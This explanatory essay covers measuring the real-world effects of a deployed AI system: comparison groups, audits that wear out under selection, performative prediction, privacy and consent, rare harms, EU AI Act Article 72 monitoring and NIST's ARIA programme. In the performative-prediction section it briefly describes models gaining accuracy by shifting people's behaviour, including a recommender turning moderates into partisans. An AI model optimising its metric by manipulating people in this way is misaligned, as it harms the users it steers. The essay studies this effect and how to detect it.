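Suppose lasting fixes fall from 540 to 500 per 1,000 tickets in a year when the company also released a buggy update. The company can't tell from these figures whether the assistant or the update caused the drop. If it has kept a random 2% of customers on last year's assistant, it can compare the two groups. If lasting fixes for the 2% fell to 470 per 1,000 tickets, the new assistant is better than the old one by 30 fixes per 1,000, and something else caused the decline.

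The company should randomly assign customers, rather than individual tickets, to the comparison group, because a bad repair can affect how someone reacts to the next one. It should also keep the group for a long time. Facebook's experiment with its clickbait penalties gave opposite results after one month and after two years. Measuring renewals takes more customers as well as more time. If 80% of customers normally renew, detecting a fall of two percentage points takes about 6,500 customers in each group.

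Last year's assistant may not know about this year's features, which makes the new version's training look more effective than it was. The company can reduce this bias by updating the old version's product manual without changing its behaviour.

Comparing two versions also doesn't show whether having an assistant helps at all. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) similarly argues that researchers can't define the effect of deploying a predictive model without considering the case where nobody deploys one. The support company would need a third group whose tickets go straight to human staff.

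### How an audit wears out

Suppose the company uses the audit to choose among 20 versions of the assistant, following up 100 closed tickets for each. All 20 are equally good, with 85% of their closed tickets staying fixed. Some will do better in the audit by chance, and the best will score about 92% on average. The company will release that version expecting a seven-point improvement, but it will be no better than the others.

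This is regressional Goodhart, and a fresh sample of tickets for the winning version would correct it but not the audit's blind spots. If developers keep choosing versions by their 30-day results, they will gradually favour versions whose repairs fail on day 40 or that leave customers too annoyed to call. The audit then has the same weakness as any other metric under optimisation, even though nobody has trained on it.

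Any decision based on the audit selects for versions that score well on it. This selection is very weak if the company withdraws one bad version a year, but strong if it picks the best of 20 every week. The company could use one audit to choose versions and a second to check the choice. It could tell developers only whether a version passed the second audit, because an exact score would give them more information to optimize against. It should also occasionally measure the outcome differently, for instance by calling after 90 days or sending a technician.

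### When a prediction changes what it predicts

A model can also stop tracking the outcome because its release changes how people behave. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the customer a high interest rate, and so makes default more likely. They call a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

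Developers usually respond to changed data by refitting the model. But the refitted model changes the data again. Let D(θ) be the data that result from deploying a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ be the loss, a measure of the model's error. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals:

A model θₛ is stable if it minimises the average ℓ on the data from D(θₛ). A model θₒ is optimal if it has the smallest average ℓ when each θ is judged on its own data, D(θ).

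A stable model may still be poor, even though it looks finished because refitting it gives the same model back. Suppose the support company forecasts which faults will return, and sends any fault with a forecast above 50% to a slow queue so that staff can focus on the others. Customers in the slow queue try their own repairs while they wait, and often make things worse. For customers with old computers, 30% of faults return after prompt help and 60% after the slow queue.

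| First forecast | Queue | Faults that return | Refitted forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Slow | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 45% | Fast | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |

Both refitted forecasts are stable and match what happens. But if the first forecast was 55%, twice as many faults return, and refitting the model again won't change that. An accuracy check won't reveal the problem, but the company could discover it by sending a few of these customers, chosen at random, to the fast queue regardless of their forecast.

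Refitting often works better than this. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges on a single stable model if

> ε < γ / β.

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by a given amount, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Roughly, people must not react too strongly to small changes in the model. The queue breaks this condition, because moving a forecast from 49% to 51% doubles the number of faults that return. A second theorem covers losses that change by at most L per unit change in the data. Any stable model is then within 2Lε/γ of any optimal one, so a stable model is also nearly optimal when people react weakly.

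When people react strongly to a model's predictions, refitting the model may never reach a stable result. For example, if a forecast of heavy traffic sends every driver another way, the road stays clear. The next forecast is for a clear road, and everyone returns.

Even the optimal model is only optimal at prediction. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, an event has a probability of ½ + μx + εθx and the model predicts ½ + θx, where x is +1 for one group and −1 for the other. The stable θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). Taking μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the results for the first group are:

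| | Prediction | Actual rate | Average loss (both groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 64% | 64% | 0.230 |
| Optimal model | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The optimal model makes exaggerated predictions, which lower its loss by making people more predictable. If the event is defaulting on a loan, more people in the first group default. The recommender gained accuracy in the same way, by turning moderates into partisans.

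The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against equating performative prediction with Goodhart's law. Customers who rearrange their finances to fool a credit model are an example of both, but in the slow queue nobody is trying to raise a score. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) looks for stable mixtures of models using as few releases as possible. This could save a company many rounds of refitting, but a stable mixture isn't necessarily a good one.

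### Consent, privacy and shared causes

Customers in a comparison group may spend a year with a worse assistant. The company should tell customers that it runs such comparisons and let them leave, even though their leaving will make the groups less alike. It should also decide beforehand what result would end the comparison early. CAST's investigators stopped early when patients on the drugs began to die. For some systems, no comparison is acceptable. For example, a hospital shouldn't keep patients on a version it knows misses more strokes.

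To follow people up, the company has to keep their contact details and link them to what they told the assistant. It can limit the intrusion by recording only whether the fault returned and deleting the link afterwards, but then it can't contact the same people later to ask about day 90.

Checking whether a system works equally well for different groups often requires sensitive data. Exposing the health-care algorithm's bias, for example, required data on patients' race. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, allows companies to use such data to detect and correct certain biases, but only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. Companies must not give other parties access to the data, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. These conditions protect people,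 but they make it harder to bring in an outside auditor or repeat the check years later.

The outcome data may also belong to someone else. If the support company bought its assistant from a developer, the developer knows how it trained the model, and the support company knows which customers renewed. Neither can audit the link between training and renewals without the other's help, so they should agree before release to share data.

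Rare harms need a different method. If none of 680 audited repairs destroyed a customer's files, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 230, which would affect more than 400 customers a quarter at a company with 100,000 tickets. The company would need to follow up about 30,000 tickets to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000. It would do better to investigate every complaint about lost files and audit a larger share of the repairs that delete anything. It must then give those repairs less weight when it calculates the overall rate, because they are overrepresented in the sample.

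Finally, a fault can return because of a bad repair, a new update or something the customer did. If 15% of faults return with the assistant and 10% return in a randomly assigned group with human support, the assistant adds a net five returned faults per 100. That figure doesn't show which customers' faults returned because of the assistant, which matters if someone has to pay compensation or report an incident. The same difficulty arises under the AI Act, which requires providers to report serious incidents. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that the draft discusses when an AI system causes harm "directly or indirectly".

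### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 72 of the AI Act makes monitoring after release compulsory for *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes some biometric systems and some AI safety components in regulated products. An ordinary software-support assistant would probably fall outside it. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, requires the provider, usually the system's developer, to:

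- set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks
- actively collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that the provider can check that it still meets the Act's requirements
- analyse how it interacts with other AI systems, where relevant
- base the monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation.

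Post-market monitoring under the EU AI Act is meant to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action, according to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*. But Article 72 doesn't require random samples or comparison groups. It requires providers to evaluate whether the system complies with the Act, which isn't the same as whether people get the outcome they want. The data "may be provided by deployers", the organisations that use the system, so a provider that wants outcome data should secure it by contract.

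The 2026 amendments complicate the starting date:

| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| The Act's general date of application, which covers Article 72 | 2 August 2026 |
| Commission guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template | Due by 2 September 2027 |
| High-risk classification and requirements for the uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk classification and requirements for AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

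The amendments postponed the high-risk rules but not Article 72. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, therefore treats the monitoring duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for certain AI in regulated products. The duty probably has little effect yet, because the rules that define a high-risk system, and the requirements a provider would monitor, don't apply until later. The European Union also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when those rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

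### Measuring real-world effects in practice

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme tests AI applications at three levels: tests of the model itself, *red-teaming*, in which people deliberately try to make it fail, and field testing. Five organisations took part in a pilot, ARIA 0.1. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes how the pilot assessed conversations through annotations and questionnaires for the testers, then combined the results in *measurement trees*. A NIST official explained in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that an evaluator can look at a single high-level score or follow the tree down to particular behaviours.

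ARIA goes beyond a benchmark because it includes people using the system. But its annotations and questionnaires mostly describe the conversation and what testers thought of it, so they are closer to an immediate rating than to a call on day 30. The programme is still developing its methods. NIST lists an evaluation planning manual, dated 18 September 2026, that sets out the parts of an ARIA-style evaluation for others to use.

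To study how AI systems are monitored after release, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and reviewed the literature. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, the resulting report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), describes unsolved problems more than it gives instructions, and it quotes practitioners who repeatedly ask for guidance on methods. A summary by the consultancy iason lists difficulties including cost, privacy, logs scattered across several systems, and a shortage of reliable data on what actually happened.
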